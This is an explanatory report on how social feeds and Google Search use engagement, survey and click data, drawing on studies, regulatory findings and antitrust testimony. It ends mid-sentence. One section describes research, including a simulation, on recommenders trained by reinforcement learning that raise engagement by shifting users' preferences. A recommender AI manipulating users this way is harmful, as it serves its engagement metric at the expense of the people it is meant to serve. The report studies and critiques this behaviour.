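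Making content more moreish, by raising p, can help users up to a point if the items that are harder to put down are also more valuable. Sessions can also get longer without any impulsive behavior, for example when a platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing.

The model can help decide what to ask in a survey. Users of the third feed wanted to see 10 items but saw 14, so asking how long they had meant to stay would expose the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against using regret about staying too long as the measure to minimize, since people who never visit have none. They suggest using the survey answers to decide how far to trust engagement for a given kind of content.

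Two assumptions make the model more reassuring than it should be. It assumes that users know how much an average visit benefits them and leave when the average visit becomes harmful, but real users may keep coming back. It also treats the preferences of a user's considered side as the true ones, which is reasonable, but answers to a one-question survey between two videos may not reflect those preferences.

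### Twitter users and the tweets they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the difference between behavior and stated preference on a real feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, without showing them the feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The questions covered the author's emotions, their own emotions, any hostility toward political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

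This table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings in the chronological feed varied.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
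| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political content, more time on the site came with less satisfaction, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' third feed.

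Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and its tweets made people happier.

However, the simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people with a feed that mostly agrees with them. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

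The side effect may be smaller on a real platform. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to pick. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single point in time.

YouTube also limits how much stated satisfaction affects its recommendations. It wrote in 2021 that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it doesn't want to recommend them. For news and scientific topics, it trains models on the judgments of human evaluators who follow written guidelines, and these models can overrule both watch time and survey answers.

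### What companies found about quality and retention

People in the industry call scores like these quality signals. They rate an item regardless of who is viewing it, and examples include ratings by paid evaluators and models that detect clickbait or copied posts. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether quality signals and surveys make people more likely to keep using a platform.

Researchers have found strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases how much people use a platform. For example, Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with ranked feeds. But the rankings that beat chronological feeds also included quality signals and many other terms, so the increase can't be attributed to engagement alone.

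Workshop participants generally believed that many quality signals raise retention further. The best public evidence comes from long experiments at Facebook and YouTube, in which demoting poor content reduced activity at first but helped later. Participants also reported that quality and predicted engagement often conflict. In 2020, Facebook found that the 1% to 2% of posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be called bad for the world by users.

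This conflict between quality and engagement is hard to measure from logs. If a feed shows only posts that are very engaging or very good, the less engaging posts that people see will all be good. Quality and engagement will then look opposed even if they are unrelated across all posts. The participants still felt they had enough other evidence of a real conflict.

There is less evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way.

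Asking users how satisfied they are with a whole platform is less useful for judging a change, because their answers barely shift. In a 2018 test, even Facebook's switch to ranking by meaningful social interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%.

Buttons such as "see less" are another form of explicit feedback. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control other than "follow", but the data can still be valuable. When Facebook trained a model on signals such as people clicking the X to close a post, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

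### Weaknesses of survey data

Predictions of survey answers are not very accurate. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Such a model can still improve a feed on average. If a platform chooses items whose predicted answers are one standard deviation above the mean, the real answers will average about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. But the prediction is a weak guide to whether a particular person will value a particular video.

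The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how likely each kind of user was to respond, based on age, region, activity and time on the platform, and giving more weight to answers from those less likely to respond. Inverse propensity weighting does the same for clicks on results that users seldom see. The correction fails if, among people who match on these traits, the happier ones are more willing to answer.

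Survey answers that accurately represent an item's audience can still mislead, because that audience isn't a random sample of the public. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. A system that relied on viewers to reject extremist videos would fail, since most of them are supporters. Opponents can also organize to give bad ratings, although a random survey is harder to manipulate this way than a dislike button.

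Survey results also depend on which question the company asks. Users answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. The survey would then reflect the company's view as much as the users'.

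Finally, a model that predicts survey answers from clicks may add little information beyond the clicks themselves. The clearest data on this come from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Every day, Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate how well a video matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, mainly from the existing ranker's predictions of likes, viewing time and other behavior, plus some new features of the user and the video.

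| | Earlier rules for guessing interest | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Correct when it says a video matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of matching videos it finds | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Based on these figures, about 39% of the videos matched viewers' interests. A rule that always guessed "no" would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than Facebook's earlier rules. The survey model is clearly more accurate than both, so the same behavioral predictions become more informative when a model learns from survey answers how to combine them. Still, more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not. It will also tend to miss differences that don't show up in its inputs, such as whether someone who watched a whole video enjoyed it or regretted it.

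### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

Facebook now uses the survey model to find candidate videos and in the final ranking, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. The test survey, like the training survey, asked about interest, so it didn't measure whether people thought their time was well spent.

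Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions for viewers of a video feed. They asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question from viewers in 18 countries. Answers to the third question best predicted whether people returned the next day, especially for people with little history on the platform. In a 14-day test, ranking with predicted answers to that question improved retention, engagement and content quality.

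The third question, about intention to return, brings the survey closer to the company's own goal. People can expect to return to something they would rather give up, and the data contain a hint of this. For videos on learning and do-it-yourself projects, intention to return correlated more strongly with whether the video was worth people's time (0.69) than with whether it matched their interests (0.55). For videos on celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with matching their interests (0.65) than with being worth their time (0.51). Ranking videos in those categories by intention to return would favor what interests people over what they consider time well spent.

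Meta also uses surveys for other predictions. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, the main Facebook feed still uses "worth your time" surveys to predict which posts people will find worthwhile. Meta's *Friend Bubbles Enhancing Social Discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes a feature that highlights videos friends have interacted with. The feature estimates which friends matter most to a viewer by combining a model trained on surveys with one trained on activity. According to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said in an interview that viewer satisfaction counts alongside watch time.

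Most of the predictions that Meta discloses are still about user behavior. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions for ranking Reels. Eight concern viewing, clicking, liking or moving on to the next video, and the other two are how likely a viewer is to hide a reel or ask to see less like it. None predicts a survey answer, but the list is incomplete, and Meta had described its survey model five months earlier.

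## Whether engagement ranking changed its users, 2019 to 2026

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that ranking changes users' preferences, which surveys and click models treat as already formed. He claimed that a system that maximizes clicks can do better than showing people what they already like. It can change them until their clicks are easier to predict, then show them items they are almost sure to click. Because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he wrote, the system would push users toward extremes. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

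### How maximizing clicks could change people

Suppose a feed can show a user local news, which they click 50% of the time, or partisan commentary, which they click 30% of the time. After ten pieces of commentary, the user likes it more and clicks 80% of the time. A ranker that predicts one click at a time will always show local news and get 50 clicks from 100 posts. A ranker that plans ahead will show commentary from the start and get 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 75 clicks, overtaking the first ranker at the 17th post.

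A system can learn such a plan through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and is rewarded for their total result over many steps. The X and YouTube rankers described earlier estimate how a viewer will respond to one showing of a post or video at a time. But YouTube and Meta have also published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

One-step rankers can change people too. If the user had clicked commentary 60% of the time from the start, the one-step ranker would have shown it immediately, and the user would have become just as keen. So evidence that a ranked feed changed its users would not show that the system gained by changing them. Users may also click more because they discovered a subject they would always have liked, which looks the same in a click log as a change in taste.

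### A simulation of shifting preferences

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's preference is a point on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and engagement is higher when an item matches it more closely. At each step, users pick one of the items on offer, with some randomness, and their preferences then drift toward whatever they expect the recommender to keep offering. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

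The researchers compared a one-step recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. They scored the chosen items against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
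| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the one-step method, but the items it recommended were worth about nothing to users when judged by their original preferences. The one-step recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. The penalty kept preferences much closer to the original ones. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%.

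The simulation shows only that Russell's mechanism can work. Carroll and colleagues chose the setup so that a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive, and they note that nobody had measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. Real people's tastes may also be harder to change. If changing them takes months and has uncertain results, a system may learn almost nothing from those distant rewards, while clicks on what people already like come immediately.

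### Switching ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones to test how ranking affected them. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Attitudes also did not change in related experiments on Meta's platforms that removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads.

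Studies of YouTube's recommendations have mostly measured what people are shown. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as finding little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. Experiments on simulated platforms, including one that imitated YouTube, have been inconclusive. Neither kind of study tests Russell's claim well, because someone can see varied videos and still be changed by them, and a short session on an imitation site can't reproduce years of use.

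Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching ranking off was the wrong test, because people whom ranking had already changed might not change back. In the summer of 2023, they recruited X users in the United States and paid each person to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. This produced two experiments, one on 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed and one on 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with similar people who stayed on their original feed.

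| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

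All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27%, compared with 22%. Conservative posts were about a fifth more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts only 3% more common.

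People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This would explain why switching ranking off had no effect in 2023, and perhaps why it had none on Facebook in 2020.

Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to ranking. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

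The results support only part of Russell's claim. Ranking changed people's opinions on current issues, and the change outlasted the posts that caused it. But ranking did not change which party people identified with, or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one. People moved in the direction of the content they were shown, and the effect came mostly from Republicans and independents. This looks more like ordinary persuasion than a system making its users more extreme so that they are easier to predict. The experiment didn't measure predictability. To do that, a platform could check whether its click predictions become more accurate for people on a ranked feed than for a long-term holdout group on a chronological one.

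### Changing the order of the posts

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed but changed what it favors, using browser extensions that can reorder posts without the platform's help. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reported a ten-day experiment on X in which they moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) summarizes their finding that showing more of these posts raised affective polarization and showing fewer lowered it. The effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth toward each party.

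Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while also moving down insults, attacks and moral outrage
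- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones a language model judged interesting to both parties
- adding news from 95 credible and ideologically varied sources

On average across the five versions, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 points. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. All five estimates were reductions, but only adding news and demoting outrage had statistically significant effects individually.

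The evidence for this effect is moderate. The average result is significant at the 5% level but apparently not at the 1% level, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one such result could be chance. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes that less likely. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts contradicting stereotypes.

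The new rankings lowered active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. A few outside researchers increased the time people spent on X while making them slightly less hostile, so X's own ranking was probably not maximizing time spent. A ranking that missed such a simple gain seems unlikely to have achieved a subtler one by changing its users.

These experiments show that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. They don't show that engagement ranking made people more hostile than they would have been without it, because the researchers compared it with feeds designed to reduce hostility. The comparisons with chronological feeds test that more directly, and they showed no effect on polarization. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, however,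 reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together increased polarization and the reading of extreme content. That experiment gives causal evidence for the mechanism but was not run on a real platform's feed.

### What the experiments could have missed

Most of the experiments lasted between ten days and six months, while many participants had used ranked feeds for years. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is enough, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish adjusting to extra ads, and political attitudes may change more slowly than listening habits. Gauthier and colleagues note that partisanship and affective polarization are especially unlikely to change over short periods, so a null result on these measures after seven weeks is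 weak evidence about the effect of a decade of ranked feeds.

The timing of the studies may also matter. Those on Facebook and Instagram took place during the 2020 presidential election, and the one by Stray and colleagues during the 2024 election. People hear about politics from many sources during an election, so changing one source may have less effect than usual. When X's feed was studied in 2023, Elon Musk had owned the company for less than a year, so the results may not apply to other platforms, or even to X today.

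A more serious problem is that experiments on a few users, including holdouts, can't detect changes that reach everyone. Suppose engagement ranking makes politicians' posts and speeches harsher, which raises everyone's hostility by 5 points, and a person's own ranked feed adds 1 point more. Both groups in an experiment are exposed to the harsher posts and speeches, so the researchers will measure only the 1 point. Facebook's internal research on European parties suggests that ranking can change what politicians post, but doesn't show by how much. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a whole platform adopted them, partly because their experiment couldn't detect such platform-wide changes and partly because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones.

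Experiments in which people stop using a platform remove more of its influence. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, according to Gauthier and colleagues. But they also lost the accounts they followed, their friends' posts and the comments, so the result can't be attributed to ranking. They still lived among people who used Facebook.

### Courts and regulators on addictive design

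In the first half of 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The jury found that the companies had designed their services to be addictive, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict concerned harm to one person and did not settle how ranking affects a population.

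In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces it, can therefore act against a company for ignoring a risk without proving how many people were harmed. By December 2026, it had issued preliminary findings on these designs against two companies:

| Date in 2026 | Service | Alleged problem |
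|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations |
| July 10 | Instagram and Facebook | The same four features |
| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes", in which the feed repeats harmful themes |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

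In February 2026, the European Commission criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission asked Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) described the legal basis for this as contestable.

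The November case is the closest to Russell's concern because it is about the recommender itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A video about what someone eats in a day is harmless alone, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer. Even a one-step ranker can produce this by showing people more of what they watch.

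The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "not interested" eventually stops having an effect. It wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

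According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, cited by Martin, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The report doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

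In September, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. A platform could comply by adding survey answers or explicit choices to its ranking, so the provision's effect would depend on how much weight the platform gave them.

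## Click data in Google Search, as court records and a leak revealed it, 2023 to 2026

For years, Google's representatives publicly denied that clicks affect the order of its search results. SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024) collects denials from Matt Cutts, Gary Ilyes and John Mueller. Its author, Rand Fishkin, had worked for years in search engine optimization, the business of helping websites rank higher, and had run experiments from 2013 to 2015 on whether clicks affect rankings. Outsiders like him could test Google's results but couldn't see how Google produced them.

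On October 18, 2023, Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, testified for the company before Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Under cross-examination, Nayak confirmed that Google ranks pages partly with Navboost, a system that stores users' past clicks (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Navboost dates from about 2005 or earlier.

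In a ProMarket article, Gandhi describes Google making a narrower claim, that click-through rates aren't important for ranking. Google could perhaps defend that claim, because Navboost is one of several hundred signals. But the broader claim that Google doesn't use clicks to rank pages contradicts Nayak's testimony.

### How Navboost and Glue work

Nayak explained the stages of a search that morning, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) records:

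1. **Retrieval.** Google's index lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. Google looks for pages that appear on the lists for all the words in the query. The lists start with the pages most likely to be good, so Google can stop once it has tens of thousands.
2. **First scoring.** Google scores these pages with many signals and keeps several hundred. Navboost is one signal, along with the words on the page, the links to it from other pages and the user's location.
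3. **Detailed scoring.** Neural networks adjust the scores of the remaining pages. One of them, RankBrain, takes so much computing power that Google runs it on only the top 20 or 30.
4. **Display.** The user sees about ten web results.

Navboost is simple compared with the neural networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit of notes from a call with lawyers and an expert witness, describes it as a table that pairs queries with documents. Each entry is the number of times users clicked a given page after a given query. Google can look up the pages for a query or the queries for a page. The table covers all users' searches from the most recent 13 months.

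Google keeps separate data for different places and for phones and desktop computers. A Google newsletter from 2014 gave the example of people searching for "Norton Pub". On desktop computers they meant a publishing company, and on phones they wanted a pub. These click counts are invented:

| Page | Clicks on desktop | Clicks on phones | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
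| A Norton pub in Rochester, New York | 100 | 500 | 600 |

A single table would put the publisher first for everyone, while separate tables put the pub first on phones. The newsletter noted that the phone data favored the Rochester pub even for people elsewhere. The pub is little use to someone in California, so Google also has to split the data by location. Nayak estimated from an old study that about 6% of queries are more typical of phones and another 6% of desktop computers, while the rest are much the same on both.

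Clicks can't help Google rank a page it has never shown. They are also a weak guide for rare queries, where a few careless clicks can outweigh the useful ones. Because clicks accumulate, older pages tend to have more than newer ones, so Google has to compensate when a user wants recent information.

Glue extends Navboost to everything on the results page that isn't an ordinary web result, such as maps, images and videos. Tangram, the system that decides which of these features to show, uses Glue as one of its signals. According to Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, the Glue data include clicks, hovers and other details of how users move through the page.

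### How Google tested using less click data

Navboost used 18 months of data until 2017, when Google cut this to 13 months. Nayak, who took part in the decision, agreed with the government's lawyer that Google had first run several kinds of experiments. One used random traffic. In another, raters compared the old and new results side by side and picked the better set. In a third, Google interleaved the two rankings for real users.

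Nayak testified that cutting the table from 18 months of click data to 13 made no meaningful difference to quality and let Google process it faster. Google's lawyer used this as evidence that more data eventually stops helping. But both data sets were very large, and Google discarded only the oldest five months, or 28% of the period. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Google would do with a tenth of its clicks, or with none.

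### Raters as a check on clicks

According to notes of the 2025 call, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated" and "a poor proxy" for improving users' experience. These may be the note-taker's words rather than Nayak's. The call was also partly about what rivals could learn from Google's data, so Google had a reason to play down the value of clicks. But the notes agree with what Nayak said under oath in 2023.

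The notes also describe an early signal based on click-through rates, which suffered from position bias. On the query "currency conversion", for example, it could favor the first link over an equally good second link. A Google engineer therefore developed a version that corrected for position.

Clickbait distorts click data even after correcting for position, because users click it wherever it appears. Nayak testified that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google makes small improvements in page quality, its live experiments tend to look worse, because users still want to click on the low-quality pages it moved down. A company that followed those experiments would therefore undo the improvements.

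Google's main measure of search quality is information satisfaction (IS), a score from 0 to 100 based on the judgments of relevance raters. About 16,000 raters around the world study a public guide of about 160 pages, pass a test on it, and judge how well results match queries and whether the results come from reliable sources. One point is a large difference. Google calculated that removing all of Wikipedia from its index would lower the score by about half a point.

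Google can reuse most of the ratings. It might have a set of 15,000 queries for which raters have already judged the results. When an engineer changes the ranking and runs the same queries again, many of the same pages come up in a different order, so the raters need to judge only the new ones. This makes tests easy to run, and a chart shown at the trial put their number at 616,386. Live experiments need more approval than these tests do.

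Raters also have weaknesses. Google staff warned in an internal presentation that raters have minutes to understand a subject that users may have years of experience with. The government's lawyer gave the example of someone who has hung 500-pound pictures before and can tell which instructions are useful. Nayak replied that raters are supposed to stand in for the typical user, who has probably never hung one. But a rater, unlike the user, also has to guess what the query meant.

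To check the raters, Google studied whether people search more when the IS score rises. They did, and the relationship was roughly linear over the range Google tested. The size of the effect is secret. Bing's experience showed that people may also search more because the results are bad, but that would have pushed Google's result in the other direction, with people searching more when the score fell.

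Google also uses both kinds of evidence to train its ranking models. It trains RankBrain on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes it on rater scores. Nayak agreed that rater scores alone wouldn't be enough to train RankBrain. Google combines the models' outputs with other signals, including page quality. Nayak said Google had not relied entirely on neural networks for ranking because engineers find them hard to understand and control.

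### The leaked list of fields

On May 27, 2024, Fishkin published the first report on more than 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation, which had been on the code-sharing site GitHub from March 27 to May 7. Erfan Azimi, who also works in search engine optimization, gave him the pages. They describe 14,014 attributes, or fields, where Google's systems can store information about web pages, links and users' behavior. Two former Google employees told Fishkin that the documents looked genuine. Gandhi reports that Google confirmed they were genuine but said some might be outdated or incomplete.

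Several fields concern clicks. Shepard, in *How Google Click Signals Drive SEO Rankings and AI Answers*, a newsletter article for marketers, explains the main ones with help from Google's patents:

- **badClicks** are short visits, in which the user soon returns to the search results.
- **goodClicks** are long visits.
- **lastLongestClicks** counts the clicks that were "last and longest in related user queries".

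For example, a user searches for how to fix a dripping tap, opens page A, returns to the results after eight seconds, opens page B, reads for four minutes and doesn't come back. In Shepard's interpretation, A gets a bad click, while B gets a good click that is also the last and longest. The leaked field combines the time spent on the page with the last click, which Chapelle and Zhang used as a sign of satisfaction in 2009.

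The field names suggest that Google had found ways around the weakness of raw clicks, at least for clickbait that disappoints people quickly. But the documents don't prove that Google's ranking uses these fields, and they don't include the fields' weights. Google might store visit lengths to detect fake clicks or evaluate experiments, and some fields may belong to systems it no longer runs.

Gandhi reasonably asks why Google would collect data on a website's age if it didn't use it. But companies often record more data than they need, and Google could use this data for something other than ranking. The evidence for Navboost is much stronger because a Google executive described it under oath.

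In Fishkin's article, Azimi said that Google created Chrome mainly to collect more data on the pages people visit. The leak is a list of fields, so it can't show why Google built the browser. Azimi also said that Google fights click spam partly by detecting patterns, and linked this to the leak's distinction between "squashed" and "unsquashed" clicks. Shepard, who writes that Google calculates squashed values for many measures, presumes that these values filter out manipulation.

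### Data or engineering

Google's click data became a legal issue because the government argued that rivals couldn't match Google's search quality without similar data. Google argued that its quality came from better engineering.

A search engine can't learn from clicks on a query it has never received. Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices, according to Mehta's ruling. An analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing over seven days found that 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

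The 93% figure exaggerates the gap in ordinary use, because it counts a phrase typed once the same as a phrase typed by millions. To protect privacy, Google removed rare queries from a data set it offered to rivals in Europe. This deleted 90% to 100% of the distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of the total search volume, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Rivals are therefore at the greatest disadvantage on rare queries, which still make up a large share of searches.

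Nayak based his case for engineering on the diminishing returns of click data. The first clicks for a query are very useful, but later ones add less and less while taking more time and money to process. Newer models also need fewer clicks, because they understand language well enough to apply what they learn from one query to similar ones. RankBrain uses a few months of logs, a later model called DeepRank uses a little more than half as much, and RankEmbed uses a small fraction of that. RankEmbed matches queries and pages by their embeddings, so it can find relevant pages that don't share the query's words. It especially improved results for rare queries.

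Other internal documents support the government's view that clicks still matter. One presentation said that BERT, the language model behind DeepRank, did not replace "big memorization systems" such as Navboost. A newsletter said that a modest amount of data is enough for understanding language, but more data is better for knowledge of the world. It added that DeepRank had far too little capacity to learn everything needed to capture users' preferences.

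Both sides can be right about diminishing returns. If extra data helps less as a company collects more, Google gains little from its 14th month of clicks, but a rival with a small fraction of the data would gain much more from the same number of clicks. A small rival could use older clicks, but these are less useful for new events. Nayak didn't know whether mostly old data with some fresh data would be enough, and said Google had not explicitly measured the value of older data.

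Nayak also testified that Google had led Bing by roughly three to four IS points at various times over 19 years, which is six to eight times the loss from removing Wikipedia. Google had more data and, by its own account, better engineers, and either or both could explain the gap. Separating the two would require giving Google's data to a rival and measuring how much the rival improved.

According to the 2025 notes, a competitor could approximate some of Google's signals from just hundreds of queries and their results. Google was warning that the government's proposals would let rivals copy it. The claim doesn't show that good engineering could produce Google's rankings from little data, because such a rival would be learning from finished rankings that already reflect the clicks of all Google's users.

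Mehta accepted parts of both arguments. He found that Google had the best search engine partly because it had hired thousands of skilled engineers and kept innovating, while Microsoft had missed the shift to phones. But he found that Google used data on its users at every stage of search, and that its illegal contracts had given it much more of that data than its rivals could get.

### Orders to share the data

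Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. On September 2, 2025, he declined to make Google sell Chrome because he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the illegal contracts. He ordered Google to give qualified competitors the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, and certain data about its index once. Google does not have to share its models, signals or raters' scores.

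In Europe, the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with other search engines. Google began offering a data set in March 2024, but it covered only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had typed in identical words over 13 months. By the time the European Commission intervened, one company had licensed the data, and only a small sample of it.

On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified what Google must do. Here are the main differences between the two orders:

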